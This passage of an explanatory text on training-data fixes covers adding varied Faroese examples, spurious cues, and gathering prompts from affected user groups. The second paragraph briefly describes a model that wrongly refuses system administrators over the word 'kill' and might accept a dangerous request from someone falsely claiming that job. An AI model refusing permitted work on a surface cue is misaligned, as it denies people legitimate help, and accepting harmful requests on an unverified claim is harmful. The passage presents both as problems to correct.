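| Thin coverage | New and varied examples from the group | Repeating the few existing examples |

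The tenant who wrote in Faroese needs a model that has learned more Faroese. Suppose a training set contains 50 Faroese examples and 9,950 others. Giving the two groups equal weight would make each Faroese example count 199 times as much as each of the others, but it would add no new words or kinds of request. The model could memorise the 50 examples and still write clumsy letters. New examples should cover different tasks and writers, and fluent speakers should check any synthetic ones. Features shared across groups can reduce the amount of new data needed if the groups have enough in common.

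Information about the user can also hide a model's reliance on a misleading cue without removing it. If a model learns that "kill" is harmless whenever the user's profile lists system administration, it will still wrongly refuse administrators who have no profile. It might also accept a dangerous request from someone who falsely claims the job. Training on balanced examples addresses the problem for all users, with or without a profile.

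When the cause is unclear, a developer can start by collecting new prompts from the affected group, having its members judge the answers, and labeling each example with the group. The new prompts may fill gaps in coverage or break a misleading correlation. If members of different groups consistently choose different answers to the same prompt, the model needs a way to determine what each user wants.
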